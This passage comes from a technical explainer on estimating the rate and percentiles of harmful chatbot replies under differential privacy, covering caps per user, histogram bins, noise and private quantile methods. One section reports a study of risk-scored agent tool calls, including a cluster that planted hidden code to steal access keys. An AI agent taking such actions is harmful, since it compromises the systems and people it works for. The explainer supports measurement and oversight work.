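Each rate more than doubled, but the largest is still only 0.07% of replies. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues list rates for eleven kinds of disallowed content, including sexual content, violence and extremism. The rates add up to about 0.31%, and the true share of replies is lower if some fall under two headings. Even if a harm score ranked all of these replies above every other reply, the 99th percentile would fall on a reply that OpenAI's content rules allow. The same would be true if all eleven rates doubled, because they would total only about 0.62%.

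A higher percentile can change while lower ones stay nearly the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found this with a measure unrelated to harm, the length of a turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

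The 99.9th percentile then fell back somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this may be partly because the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February. New users can dilute a tail of harm scores in the same way. If another million light users joined the invented service, the share of replies above 0.8 would fall from 1.10% to 0.80%, and the 99th percentile would drop to 0.8 or below. But the number of such replies would rise from 219,800 to 239,800, and more people would receive them. A company that publishes a rate or a percentile should therefore also publish the total number of replies.

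### What an average risk score hides

The same Anthropic study came close to measuring a tail of harm directly. Claude scored the risk of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 meant it could do substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and reported each cluster's mean risk.

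The highest mean it lists is 6.0, for a cluster of calls that planted hidden code to steal access keys. (Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests.) Every call in that cluster may have scored 6, or half may have scored 2 and half 10. Low means can be just as uninformative. A cluster of routine checks on computer systems had a mean risk of 1.1. Scores range from 1 to 10, so each call that scores 10 adds 9 points above the minimum, and up to about 1.1% of the calls in that cluster could have scored 10 if all the others scored 1.

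Some of the tail is missing because Anthropic drops small clusters here too. The sample also gives more weight to customers whose agents make many calls in a row, just as a reply-level tail gives more weight to heavy users. Anthropic describes the scores as better suited to comparing actions with each other than to judging any one action in absolute terms, which is a reason to count scores instead of averaging them. Ten counts, one for each risk score, would show the tail far better than the means do. The study does include one figure of this kind, the roughly 0.8% of calls that appeared to be irreversible.

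### Fixing the measure in advance

The company has to choose the unit before it collects anything, because it erases the per-user histograms once it has added them up, and nobody can work out from 20 totals how many people received a reply above 0.8. It also has to fix the period in advance, at least if it is counting people. But the exceedance rate, the quantile and an approximate tail average all come from the same noisy totals, so calculating all three uses no extra privacy budget.

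A company that picks its headline figure after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their categories, scoring rule and measurement window (7 to 21 days after release) before they looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had registered one of the earlier rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method, and they reported the correction.

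A reasonable first step is for the company to write down whether it wants to measure the model's output, the number of people reached or the average person's experience, and choose the unit to match. It should then describe the least serious reply it would want to count, find the score the grader gives such replies, and set the threshold there, on the edge of a bin. The exceedance rate at that threshold should be the main figure. A quantile is a helpful addition if its tail share is no larger than the share of cases the harm affects, so a harm in 0.1% of replies calls for the 99.9th percentile or higher. A tail average is worth publishing only if the company can justify treating the distances between its scores as meaningful.

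The tail must also contain enough cases to measure. In the invented week, the worst 0.1% contains 19,900 replies, but the worst one in a million contains only about 20. Williams and colleagues similarly note that, with their own method, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million.

For the invented week, the company wants to measure the model's output, so it ranks replies, sets the threshold at 0.8 and reports the 99th percentile alongside the exceedance rate. This percentile gives little information about the very worst replies, so the company keeps a second threshold at 0.95 for those. Counting replies instead of people makes privacy harder to protect, because a single heavy user can change the count by as much as 1,000 instead of only 1.

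## Turning each user's scores into a bounded histogram

In the invented week, the company wants to count replies, and a heavy user receives 1,000. Before adding noise, the company has to sort each person's replies into bins and decide how much one person may add to the totals. A tight limit reduces the sensitivity and therefore the noise, but it can also change which tail the histogram measures.

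### From replies to bins

The company finds the bin for each reply by dividing the reply's score by 0.05 and rounding up. (A score of exactly 0 goes into the first bin.) Rounding up puts a score of exactly 0.80 in the sixteenth bin, just below the threshold. This matters if the grader tends to give round numbers, because many scores may then fall exactly on a bin edge.

If a heavy user has 1,000 replies and 20 score above 0.8, nine of those might fall in bin 17, five in bin 18, four in bin 19 and two in bin 20. The other 980 fall in lower bins. The company holds these counts until it adds them to other users' counts.

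If the histogram counts each user's scores without a limit, its sensitivity is infinite and no finite amount of noise is enough, because someone could use a script to send any number of messages from one account. This matters even if no real user has done so. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) explains that the noise must hide hypothetical users as well as real ones, since an outsider could otherwise infer that they were absent.

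### Three ways to limit one user

The company can count at most C replies from each person. For anyone over that cap, it can draw C replies at random or scale their histogram down to a total of C. With a cap of 50, scaling turns the heavy user's counts of 980 and 20 into 49 and 1, and a random draw gives the same result on average. Some systems keep the first C records, which is riskier here because a person's first 50 replies of the week may not resemble the rest.

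Removing one person then changes the 20 totals by at most C altogether, so the sensitivity is C. (Many papers compare datasets in which one person's data is replaced, not removed, and their figure for a whole histogram is 2C.)

Shrinking wastes less data than drawing at random, but the gain is limited. In *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues proved that when estimating a mean, the best cap gives at most four times the variance of the best weighting. In their examples, the ratio approached 1.5. They assumed that everyone's data comes from the same distribution.

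Alternatively, the company can divide each person's counts by their number of replies, so that every histogram adds up to 1. The heavy user then adds 0.98 below the threshold and 0.02 above it. Or the company can keep only each person's worst score, in which case this user adds a single count to bin 20. Both methods have a sensitivity of 1.

The table shows each method's result for the invented week. The last column is the standard deviation of the noise on a single count above 0.8, as a share of that count, at ε = 1.

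| Method | Sensitivity | What the tail describes | Share above 0.8 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 replies | 1,000 | All replies | 1.10% | 0.64% |
| Cap of 50 replies | 50 | Replies, with heavy users cut back | 0.29% | 0.24% |
| Scaled to total one | 1 | The average person's replies | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Worst score only | 1 | People | 2.96% | 0.005% |

Another option is to count each person once in every bin their scores fall into, much as *Lowering the cost of anonymization* does when counting which browsers people use to visit a website. That would have a sensitivity of 20, since one person can have scores in all 20 bins. It would also count the heavy user described above four times in the tail, so keeping only each person's worst score is better for counting people.

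The worst-score histogram needs so little noise that the company could publish it alongside the reply histogram. If it gave 0.9 of its ε to the replies and 0.1 to the worst scores, the noise on the reply count would rise only from 1,414 to 1,571, and the noise on the count of 29,600 people would be about 14. But a single false alarm among a heavy user's 1,000 replies is enough to put that person in the tail of the worst-score histogram.

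### What a cap does to the estimate

A cap of 50 does not affect the light users, who still have 9.9 million replies, of which 19,800 score above 0.8. It cuts the heavy users' replies from 10 million to 500,000, and their replies above 0.8 from 200,000 to 10,000. The estimated exceedance rate is therefore 29,800 out of 10.4 million, or 0.29%, while the true rate is 1.10%.

| Cap | Heavy users' share of counted replies | Estimated share above 0.8 | Standard deviation of noise on the count |
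|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.22% | 14 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.29% | 71 |
| 200 | 17% | 0.50% | 283 |
| 500 | 34% | 0.80% | 707 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.10% | 1,414 |

At a cap of 10, everyone contributes the same number of replies, so the result weights every person equally. More data doesn't help. With 100 million users in the same proportions, a cap of 50 would still give 0.29%.

With a cap of 1,000, the bias is gone, and the noise is 0.64% of the 219,800 replies above the threshold. If the company gets that count by adding the four noisy bins above 0.8, the noise doubles to about 1.3%. The high cap is therefore clearly better for this service.

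Scaling up the capped counts would undo the benefit of a low cap, because counting each of a heavy user's 50 replies 20 times raises the sensitivity back to 1,000. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) offers a correction that uses only the noisy total, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. It assumes that each person's count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. The correction calculates how much a cap would remove on average from such counts and adds that amount back. It also reduced the bias on real datasets, but it would fail in the invented week. If the company capped the number of replies above 0.8 at five per person, the total would be 69,800, or 0.07 per person. A Poisson count with an average of 0.07 almost never reaches five, so the correction would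 add back almost nothing, although the cap had removed 150,000 replies.

### When a low cap is better

For a single count, Amin and colleagues worked out the best cap. If person i contributes xᵢ replies and the cap is T, the expected error is at most

T/ε + Σ max(0, xᵢ − T).

The term T/ε is the average size of the noise, and the sum is the number of replies lost to the cap. Raising T by one adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one reply from every person still above the cap. The total error therefore falls as T rises until only about 1/ε people are above the cap, so the best T is the ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest contribution. If the company were counting all replies at ε = 1, moving the cap from 50 to 51 would recover 10,000 replies and increase the average noise by one reply.

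They tested the rule on MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people, by estimating the total number of ratings. Capping at the median, a common rule of thumb, and capping at the 95th percentile were each best for at most one value of ε. In the invented week, the median and the 95th percentile are both ten replies, and capping there would give an exceedance rate of 0.22%.

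A low cap gives a more accurate estimate when few users exceed it. Suppose the service had only 1,000 users, ten of them heavy. About 220 replies would score above 0.8, and a cap of 1,000 would add noise of 1,414 to that count. As a share of all replies, the estimate would be 1.10%, give or take 7.1 percentage points, which is too noisy to be useful. A cap of 10 would give 0.22%, give or take 0.14 points. This estimate is badly biased, but the one from the higher cap is likely to be much further from the truth.

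The same holds for one extreme account. If a script received 500,000 replies in the invented week, a cap high enough to count them all would add noise of about 707,000, more than three times the number of harmful replies. Counting 1,000 of the script's replies and discarding the rest is far better.

A low cap is also better when heavy users receive harmful replies at the same rate as everyone else. If that rate were 0.2%, the estimate with a cap of 50 would be unbiased, and the noise would be 0.3% of the count above 0.8. With a cap of 1,000, the noise would be 3.6% of the count. But the company can't assume heavy users have the same rate, because one of the things it wants to find out is whether their rate is higher.

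### Choosing the cap without peeking

A single cap has to work for all the counts in a histogram. Liu, Suresh and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that, for d bins with Laplace noise, a good cap is the ⌈d/ε⌉-th largest of the users' reply counts. The expected error, summed over all bins, is then at most twice the error from the best possible cap. With 20 bins and ε = 1, the company would use the 20th largest count, which is 1,000 in the invented week and 10 in the service with 1,000 users.

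If nobody can list the bins in advance, as with all the words people might type, their guarantee is weaker, and the error may exceed the best by a logarithmic factor. They tested this setting on 1,000 words from a collection of tweets. The best cap gave a total error of 12.5% of the word count, and their privately chosen cap gave 14.8%. Capping at the 90th percentile of users gave 27%, and capping at the median gave 59%.

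These guarantees limit total error across the histogram, not error in the tail. Nearly all replies fall in the harmless bins, so a cap can keep total error low even if the count of the few replies scoring above 0.8 is wrong.

A different optimal method can estimate a tail very badly. In *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) looked for the method with the smallest worst-case error over all possible datasets. Their method squeezes a heavy user's values towards the middle of the range instead of discarding them. On samples from common distributions, its average error was much smaller than that of the 2019 rule. But suppose the 1,000-user service used it at ε = 0.1 to estimate the share of replies above 0.8, scoring those replies 1 and the rest 0. The method would turn a heavy user's zeros into 0.495 and ones into 0.505,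 and the estimate would be about 25%. Squeezing towards the middle is sensible if a rate of 90% is as plausible as a rate of 1%, which is never true of a tail.

All these rules use private facts about the users, such as the 20th largest number of replies. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024) warns that choosing a cap from the data without privacy protection voids the formal guarantee, even if an analyst only got a rough sense of the right number while exploring the data.

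The usual remedy is a private quantile. *Click Without Compromise* (Xiao, Du et al., 2024) uses one to cap how many purchases each person adds to a daily advertising report. The algorithm scores each candidate cap by how closely the number of people at or below it matches the target, then draws a cap at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. One person can change a score by at most 1, so the draw reveals little about anyone. Running the algorithm every day would use up the privacy budget, so after the first few days the method changes the cap only if a noisy check detects a shift in usage.

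Researchers disagree about how much of the privacy budget should go to choosing the cap. In their 2023 experiments, Liu and Suresh's team spent ε = 0.1 on this and ε = 1 on the histogram, and found that this was enough to get close to the best cap. Xiao and colleagues found that advertising counts were very sensitive to the cap and argue for a larger share.

In the invented week, a private quantile could set the cap too high at any privacy budget. Nobody received more than 1,000 replies, so if the target is the 20th largest number, every cap from 1,000 upwards gets the same score. The draw is as likely to produce 5,000 as 1,000, and a cap of 5,000 would add five times as much noise. A public rule would be safer. If the service publicly limits everyone to 1,000 messages a week, the company can use that number as the cap without looking at anyone's data.

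Any cap also requires the company to know which replies went to the same person. Amin and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that this conflicts with data minimisation, because the company has to keep an identifier it could otherwise delete. A cap also protects each account rather than each person, so the people most worried about privacy may get the least protection. If someone opens a new account for each embarrassing question, each account gets a separate guarantee, and three accounts at ε = 1 add up to ε = 3 for that person.

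### Whether more replies per person help

If the privacy guarantee covered each reply separately, a person with 1,000 replies would be as useful to the analyst as 1,000 people with one reply each, but this isn't true when the guarantee covers all of a user's replies together.

Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning discrete distributions*, studied a histogram of k bins in which every user gives m samples, and asked how many users it takes to bring the total error in the bins' shares down to α. For Laplace noise on the summed counts, the answer is, up to constant factors,

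k/(mα²) + k/(εα).

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as people give more samples. The second is the error added by privacy, which does not depend on m. If people send ten times as many messages, the totals are ten times larger, but so is the noise needed to hide one person. For 20 bins, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, the privacy term is 2,000 users, whether each has ten replies or a thousand. If the guarantee covered single replies instead, the term would be 2,000 *replies*. The 2021 paper also proves that no method using only the summed counts can do better.

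Processing each person's histogram before adding them up can reduce the number of users needed. If everyone's replies come from the same distribution and each person has m replies, their shares in a given bin differ by only about 1/√m. The program can therefore limit each share to a narrow band, so the noise only has to hide changes within that band. This cuts the privacy term by a factor of about √m. With 1,000 replies each, the 2,000 users needed fall to about 63, ignoring logarithmic factors.

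*Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern for several other tasks. The error added by privacy falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of samples per user, but as 1/n, where n is the number of users. Having 100 times as many replies from each person thus divides that error by 10, while having 100 times as many people divides it by 100. *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* (Agarwal, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) shows that any useful estimate needs at least about 1/ε people, however much data each one gives.

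The company could apply this idea to its tail count by capping each person's replies above 0.8 at 40, instead of capping all their replies at 1,000. If replies are independent, a heavy user has 20 replies above 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so almost nobody has more than 40. The noise on the count would fall from 1,414 to 57, with almost no bias. However, the company would have to publish the total number of replies separately, which would use more of the privacy budget, and this method works for only one threshold at a time.

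It also fails if harm is concentrated. In an extreme case, if 200 heavy users received only harmful replies, a cap of 40 replies per user would count 8,000 of their 200,000. A noisy count of the users above the cap would give some warning of this and use little of the privacy budget, since its sensitivity is 1.

The √m results all assume that users are alike, and people who use chat models are not. Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, let each user have a different rate. If the rates have mean p and variance σ², the rate observed in k replies from one user has the variance

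p(1 − p)/k + (1 − 1/k)σ².

As k grows, the first part approaches zero and the second approaches σ². So after enough replies from one person, another adds very little information about the average person.

Their method still requires that people's usage be unrelated to their rates. The invented week breaks that condition, because heavy users' rate is ten times that of light users. In such cases, Cummings and colleagues recommend estimating each group separately. The company could publish one histogram for people with up to ten replies and another for everyone else. Each person would appear in only one, so both could use the full ε = 1. The light users' count of 19,800 would then have noise of 14 instead of 1,414, and readers could see that most harmful replies went to heavy users.

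### Where to put the edges

Equal-width bins are too coarse in the tail. Sixteen of the 20 bins cover replies scoring below 0.8, where only the total count is needed to compute the exceedance rate, while a single bin holds every reply above 0.95. That bin contains the worst 0.1% of replies, so the histogram can't locate any percentile above the 99.9th more precisely than somewhere in that bin.

The company could merge the lower bins and add narrower ones at the top. This would not weaken the privacy guarantee or require more noise per bin, because each reply still falls in exactly one bin. But a narrow bin holds fewer replies than a wide one and gets the same amount of noise. The top bin has about 19,900 replies. Splitting it in half leaves about 9,950 in each bin, and with a cap of 1,000 the noise is 14% of that count. Splitting it into ten leaves about 1,990 in each, and the noise is 71%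 of the count. Two or three bins above 0.95 are probably as many as this service can use.

The company has to choose the bin edges without looking at the week's scores. If it placed them so that every bin held the same number of replies, an edge might fall exactly on one person's score, and publishing the edge would reveal that score. As *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains, a bin that appears in the results only when somebody is in it also reveals that person's presence, however much noise the company adds to the count. The company should therefore publish all 20 bins, including the empty ones.

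The company can choose the bin edges more safely by running the grader on public or synthetic conversations to see how the scores spread out, or by using last week's published histogram without further privacy loss. It should put an edge at every threshold it plans to report. The equal bins in the invented week already have edges at 0.8 and 0.95, so the example keeps those bins.

Once the company has deleted the scores, it can't find out where in a bin they were. The 99th percentile of 0.81 calculated earlier depends on assuming that scores are spread evenly within each bin. The counts alone show only that the 99th percentile is between 0.80 and 0.85, and that the average of the worst 1% is between 0.85 and 0.90. If the company decides a month later that 0.88 would have been a better threshold, it can tell only that the share of replies above 0.88 is between 0.30% (the share above 0.90) and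 0.60% (the share above 0.85). It also can't rescore old replies with a better grader unless it has kept the text.

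## Adding noise and reading off the quantile

Suppose the company starts with the histogram of people's worst scores, which has a sensitivity of 1. A trusted aggregator compiles it. Users have to trust this program because it sees every user's histogram before noise is added.

The earlier sections set only the total share of people above 0.8, which is 2.96%. To divide that share among the bins, we assume that replies are independent and that harmful replies are spread over the top four bins in the same proportions as before, with one in 11 scoring above 0.95. The second column below shows the resulting distribution of people in the tail. The top bin has the most people because about 84% of heavy users have at least one reply above 0.95 among their thousand.

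| Worst score | People | Noise | Published count | Running total from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95–1.00 | 10,178 | −1 | 10,177 | 10,177 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 5,167 | +2 | 5,169 | 15,346 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 5,402 | 0 | 5,402 | 20,748 |
| 0.80–0.85 | 8,876 | −3 | 8,873 | 29,621 |

### From noisy counts to a percentile

The aggregator sums the users' histograms, adds separate Laplace noise of scale 1 to each of the 20 bins (so ε = 1), rounds the results to whole numbers and erases the true counts. The remaining steps are post-processing, which anyone with the published counts can do.

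An analyst first needs to know how many people make up 1% of users. The number of users is private under the add-or-remove definition, but the analyst can estimate it by summing all 20 noisy bins, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the sum is 1,000,004, 1% is 10,000 people, with an error of far less than one person.

Next, the analyst adds up the bin counts, starting with the highest scores, until the running total passes 10,000. Starting at the top limits the noise in the total because the tail covers few bins. Here the first bin alone passes 10,000, so the 99th percentile of worst scores lies between 0.95 and 1.00.

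To get a single number, the analyst can interpolate. If the 10,177 people are spread evenly across the top bin, the score that 10,000 of them exceed is

1.00 − 0.05 × 10,000/10,177 = 0.951.

*Privacy-preserving Quantile Treatment Effect Estimation for Randomized Controlled Trials* (Yao, Li and Lu, 2024) interpolates this way. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) instead returns the bin edge whose running total comes closest to the target. That would be 0.95 here.

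The assumption that worst scores are spread evenly within the top bin is slightly wrong, because a heavy user often has two or three replies there, and the worst of them tends to be near the upper end. If the *replies* are spread evenly within the bin, the true 99th percentile is 0.952. The error is small, but a reader can't confirm that from the published counts.

Yao and colleagues' results show how large an error a wide bin can cause. They took randomised experiments from a large internet company and compared the 99th percentile of a metric between two groups of users, once from the full data and once from histograms. With 100 bins whose edges were the percentiles of past data, a single bin covered everything around the 99th percentile. In one experiment with a million observations, the estimated difference was off by 1,660%, although the difference itself was small, which inflates the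 percentage error. With 1,000 bins it was off by 0.4%. For the same metric, 100 bins of equal width gave extremely accurate estimates at the 99th percentile, because 88 of them happened to lie near it.

The company can use much narrower bins for worst scores than for replies, where the noise is a thousand times larger. If it splits the top bin into 50 bins of width 0.001, those around the 99th percentile hold roughly 100 people each. Counting down to them from 1.00 means summing nearly 50 noisy bins, and the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of about 10 people, a tenth of the number in one narrow bin. The analyst would then know the 99th percentile to within about 0.001 without assuming anything about how scores are spread.

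### Negative counts and totals that go backwards

An empty bin gets noise too, and about half the time the result is negative. Tao and Sarwate (2025), in *Functional Approximation Methods for Differentially Private Distribution Estimation*, describe setting negative counts to zero as part of the ordinary histogram method, and Yao and colleagues do the same. Setting them to zero makes the table look sensible and is harmless in a full bin, but it biases a sparse tail upwards because only the positive errors remain. At ε = 1, an empty bin then has an average count of 0.5 people, so fifty empty bins at the top of the scale would add 25 people who don't exist. In the reply histogram with a cap of 1,000, they would add 25,000 replies.

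It is better to sum the bins before correcting negative counts, because the raw sum of the bins above 0.8 is an unbiased estimate of the tail count. If that sum is below zero, the analyst can report zero with its margin of error.

Negative counts also make the running total fall, which can't happen with true counts. If the total reaches 40 and the next bin's count is −3, it drops to 37 and crosses a target of 38 people a second time. Lalanne, Garivier and Gribonval (2023), in *Private Statistical Estimation of Many Quantiles*, keep the negative counts and take the first point at which the total reaches the target.

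The alternative is to replace the whole curve with the nearest one that never decreases, where distance is the total squared error over all bins. In this case the 40 and the 37 would both become 38.5. Rameshwar, Tandon and Sharma (2024), in *Optimal Tree-Based Mechanisms for Differentially Private Approximate CDFs*, found that repairs of this kind also reduce the error. The true curve never decreases, and the curves that never decrease form a convex set, so moving to the nearest curve in that set cannot increase the total squared error, though it can make an individual bin worse.

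### What the interval has to cover

Tao and Sarwate split the error of a private distribution estimate into approximation error, sampling error and privacy error. For the 99th percentile of worst scores, the three differ greatly in size.

The noise added for privacy barely changes the interpolated score. At ε = 1, the noise on the top bin exceeds 3 people only 5% of the time, and an error of 3 people changes the score by 0.000015.

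Whether there is any sampling error depends on the question. If the company wants to know what happened in this particular week, it has counted everybody and there is none. If it wants to know what the model does in general, the week is a sample, and another week with the same model and the same kind of users would have given somewhat different counts. Yao and colleagues handle this by working with ranks. The number of people above the true 99th percentile varies by chance with a standard deviation of

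√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 99.5.

The analyst adds the noise variance of 2 to the sampling variance of 9,900, which leaves the standard deviation at 99.5. A 95% interval runs from the 9,805th to the 10,195th person from the top. Interpolating at these ranks gives scores of 0.952 and 0.950.

The approximation error comes from the bins, and with the original 20 bins it is much larger than the other errors. These bins show only that the 99th percentile is between 0.95 and 1.00, or about 0.951 if scores are spread evenly within that range. For the model in general, the 99th percentile could be slightly below 0.95, because the sampling interval extends just below that value.

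For replies, the sampling error is harder to calculate because one person's replies resemble each other. If all 19.9 million replies were independent, the count of replies above 0.8, which is 219,800, would have a standard deviation of 466. But a different sample of a million users might include a few more heavy users, each adding about 20 harmful replies. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation to about 1,010. Yao and colleagues apply this kind of correction, calculating it from each user's histogram.

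A company that erases the per-user histograms must therefore work out the correction before erasing them. Since the correction depends on private data, publishing it uses some of the privacy budget. If the company has the correction, it can estimate the exceedance rate and its uncertainty. With a cap of 1,000, the noise in the four bins above 0.8 has a standard deviation of 2,828, the combined standard deviation is about 3,000, and the exceedance rate is 1.10%, give or take 0.03 percentage points.

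The company publishes the type and scale of its noise, so an analyst can add the known variance. The analyst should not rely on a spread estimated from the noisy per-user data to account for the noise. When Yao and colleagues simulated that approach at various values of ε, the noise biased the standard errors.

### One histogram or a tree of them

The noise on a running total grows with the number of bins in it. Each bin's noise has a variance of 2/ε² at sensitivity 1, and the variances of independent errors add up. The sum of k bins therefore has a variance of 2k/ε² and a standard deviation of

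√(2k)/ε.

At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the total error is 2.8 for four bins, 5.7 for 16 bins, and 14 for 100 bins. It grows with the square root of the number of bins, k, because the errors partly cancel.

Counting the people above a threshold directly works for a single threshold, since the answer needs only one noisy number and the noise is 1.4. It works poorly for all 19 thresholds between 20 bins, because a person in the top bin is above every one of them, so each count needs noise for a sensitivity of 19. Rameshwar and colleagues derive the total squared error of both methods and show that the histogram has the lower error when there are four or more bins.

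A tree is a compromise between the two. The aggregator publishes several histograms of the same people, first with single bins, then with pairs, then with groups of four, and so on. Pillutla and colleagues give the example of a sum over 15 bins, which needs only four numbers from the tree: a group of eight, a group of four, a pair and a single bin. But each person now appears once at every level, so with h levels the sensitivity is h, and every count carries noise of scale h/ε.

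A tail count uses at most one group from each level, so its standard deviation is at most

h√(2h)/ε.

This is more than √(2k)/ε unless k exceeds h³. Twenty bins need five levels, which makes h³ 125, so the tree's worst case is far worse than the flat histogram's. Even in the tree's best case, when the tail coincides with a single group, the standard deviation is 7.1, compared with 6.2 for the sum of 19 of the 20 flat bins.

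Trees become useful when the bins are very fine and the threshold is in the middle of the range. The table shows the standard deviation for a typical threshold at ε = 1 with about a million bins (2²⁰).

| Method | Levels | Counts added up | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat histogram | 1 | 524,288 | 1,024 |
| Tree, groups split in 2 | 20 | 10 | 89 |
| Tree, groups split in 16 | 5 | 37.5 | 43 |

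Splitting groups in 16 requires adding up more counts but reduces the number of levels, and with it the noise on every count. Rameshwar and colleagues calculated the best split for a large number of bins and got about 17. (They use the replacement definition, which doubles the noise in all the methods alike.)

A flat histogram works best at the end of the scale, where the harm tail is. With 1,000 bins of width 0.001, scores above 0.95 fill only 50 bins, and the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of 10. In a ten-level tree, the noise in a single count has a standard deviation of 14. The company should therefore use a flat histogram unless it also needs accurate medians, or shares between any two scores, at high resolution.

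### Drawing the quantile directly

Several algorithms return a noisy quantile without using a histogram. They need the scores themselves, so the aggregator has to run them before it erases anything, and every later request for another percentile uses more of the privacy budget.

The basic one is the exponential mechanism, the same kind of random draw that can choose a cap. To find the 99th percentile of worst scores, the program sorts the million scores and looks at the gaps between neighbouring ones. All values inside a gap leave the same number of people above them. If that number differs from 10,000 by d, the gap gets the weight

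exp(−εd/2) × the width of the gap.

The program picks a gap with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a value at random within it. At ε = 1, a gap that is off by ten people is about 150 times less likely to be picked than an equally wide gap in the right place. The exponent has a factor of 2 because one person can change both d and the sum of all the weights.

If the gaps between scores are about equally wide, the error in rank has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people, the same as the noise on four histogram bins. Uneven gaps make the error larger. Lalanne, Garivier and Gribonval quote a bound that depends on the smallest gap. If all scores are at least a trillionth apart, the error is below 62 people with 95% probability at ε = 1, or only 0.6% of the 10,000 people in the tail.

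*Differentially Private Quantiles* (Gillenwater, Joseph and Kulesza, 2021) compared this method with a tree on samples of 1,000 points at ε = 1. For a single quantile, the tree misplaced roughly ten times as many points. The paper also introduces a joint version for several quantiles, which scores each set of candidate values by how closely the number of points between neighbouring values matches the target number. The sensitivity of that score is 2 for any number of quantiles, so the program doesn't have to divide ε among them. For up to about 30 quantiles, the joint version's average error was two to three times smaller than that of the next best method.

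Kaplan, Schnapp and Stemmer (2021), in *Differentially Private Approximate Quantiles*, use a simpler method that splits the data recursively. Suppose the company wants the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. The program first estimates the 99th and splits the scores there. The 99.9th percentile of everyone is the 90th percentile of the people above the split, and the 95th is roughly the 96th percentile of the people below it. Each person is on only one side, so the last two estimates together use no more of the privacy budget than one would, and each of the three can use ε/2 instead of ε/3. This advantage grows quickly with the number of quantiles, because the number of rounds rises only with its logarithm. They report lower error and much shorter running times than the joint method.

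In *Differentially Private Quantiles with Smaller Error*, Imola, Boninsegna and colleagues (2025) have since improved on recursive splitting. They cut out a slice of the data around each target rank and use random shifts to hide where the slices begin. Their error was half that of recursive splitting when they estimated 200 quantiles. The method requires the quantiles to be some distance apart, and it helps little when there are only two or three.

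A histogram is often better for estimating so many quantiles. Lalanne, Garivier and Gribonval compared recursive splitting with a noisy histogram of 200 bins, using 10,000 data points and ε = 0.1. The histogram became the more accurate method once the number of quantiles reached between 10 and 40, depending on the shape of the data.

The direct methods offer little advantage for a harm report, even though it needs only two or three percentiles. For worst scores, the histogram's noise is negligible, and narrow bins at the top remove most of the interpolation error. The histogram also provides exceedance rates at every bin edge for the same privacy budget. For replies, the direct methods are no less noisy, because one heavy user can shift a rank by 1,000 and the weights have to allow for that. The direct methods make most sense for a company that can't place its bins because it doesn't know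 in advance where the tail will be.

Durfee (2023), in *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation*, removes the need for an upper limit on the data. The method starts at the lowest possible value and repeatedly raises its guess by a small percentage. At each step it compares a noisy count of the people below the guess with a noisy target, and it stops the first time the count is higher. It releases only the stopping point, so the privacy loss does not grow with the number of steps. Durfee's method would shift harm scores to run from 1 to 2, and covering that scale in increases of 0.1% would take at most 694 steps. In Durfee's tests, the search did much better than the exponential mechanism on the very highest quantiles.

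### When many scores are identical

Language models used as graders tend to give round scores. If thousands of people have a worst score of exactly 0.95, the exponential mechanism can fail completely, because the gap between two identical scores has zero width and the mechanism therefore gives it zero weight.

Suppose 8,000 people have a worst score of exactly 1, another 7,000 have exactly 0.95, and nobody is in between. The 10,000th person from the top has a score of 0.95, which is the correct 99th percentile. Any value between 0.95 and 1 has 8,000 people above it, which is 2,000 too few, while a value just below 0.95 has 15,000 above it, which is 5,000 too many. The program will therefore almost certainly choose the gap between 0.95 and 1 and return a random number from it, even with more data.

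Lalanne, Gastaud and colleagues (2023), in *Private Quantiles Estimation in the Presence of Atoms*, prove that the joint method has this flaw too. In their simplest example, every data point is 0 and the allowed range is −1 to 1. The private median is then a uniformly random number from the whole range. Their remedy is to add a little random jitter to every score first. In our earlier example, jitter of up to 0.001 either way would spread the 7,000 people's scores over a narrow band around 0.95, and the program would find a gap inside it. The privacy guarantee is unaffected. On US census data about earnings and dividends, where many people report zero, jitter reduced the error by up to several orders of magnitude. Small jitter changed almost nothing on smooth data.

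Ties are less of a problem with a histogram. Scores of exactly 0.95 fall in the bin from 0.90 to 0.95. Interpolation would put the 99th percentile at 0.936, which is wrong, but by no more than the width of the bin. If a grader only gives multiples of 0.05, each bin holds a single possible score, so the analyst should report that score instead of interpolating.

### The highest score and the 99th percentile

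Ramsay and Diaz-Rodriguez prove that the exponential mechanism, the joint method and recursive splitting are almost always inconsistent for extreme quantiles, which means that these methods' estimates need not approach the truth as the data grows. Durfee's search is consistent.

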